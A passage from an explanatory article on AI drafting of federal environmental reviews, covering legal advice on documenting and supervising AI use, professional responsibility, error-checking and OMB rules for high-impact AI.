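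Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises companies seeking permits, reaches a similar practical conclusion. Its lawyers think opponents may use an agency's reliance on AI against the agency even when the document contains no errors. They advise businesses to make sure that the agency documents its use of AI, supervises it properly and can explain it to outsiders. For the heron section, this could mean keeping the survey page each number came from and a note of who checked the number. Such records can also help opponents if they show, for example, that one person approved 80 pages in an afternoon.

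Schramm puts the responsibility on individuals as well as agencies. NAEP's code of ethics makes members personally responsible for the validity of data and analysis produced under their direction. This professional duty doesn't make a biologist the defendant in a NEPA lawsuit, but it means members can't excuse errors by blaming the software. Schramm's rule is to use AI output only if one can explain how it was produced, verify its sources independently and defend it in public.

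Supporters of AI drafting fairly point out that people make mistakes too. Several of the published, human-drafted sections in DraftNEPABench lacked citations or contained outdated law. Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026) reports that Emily Domenech, who heads the Permitting Council, expects new AI tools at three agencies to cut waiting times sharply and remove human errors. The $14 million programme deliberately avoids using AI's full reasoning abilities, which should limit some of the risks.

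AI may be more useful for finding errors than for avoiding them in a first draft. Schramm expects newer models to search whole administrative records for contradictions and unsupported conclusions. An agency could run such a check before publication and find that its wildlife section contradicts its survey on the herons. Opponents could run the same check afterwards. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting. Public Oversight Must Keep Up* also suggests that advocates and the public could use PermitAI's search tools to learn from past decisions. As these checks become easier to run, an agency that skips them will find it harder to explain why it missed a plain contradiction in its own file.

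Federal rules on AI leave much of this to the agencies. The White House budget office issued two memoranda on agencies' use of AI in April 2025, as Mondaq's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* notes. One, M-25-21, requires testing and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI that writes a first draft for specialists to check and rewrite probably falls outside that definition, but the case for treating it as high-impact is much stronger if they approve the draft without checking it. The memoranda are addressed to agencies, so they don't directly govern a company that uses a chatbot to write the EIS for its own mine.
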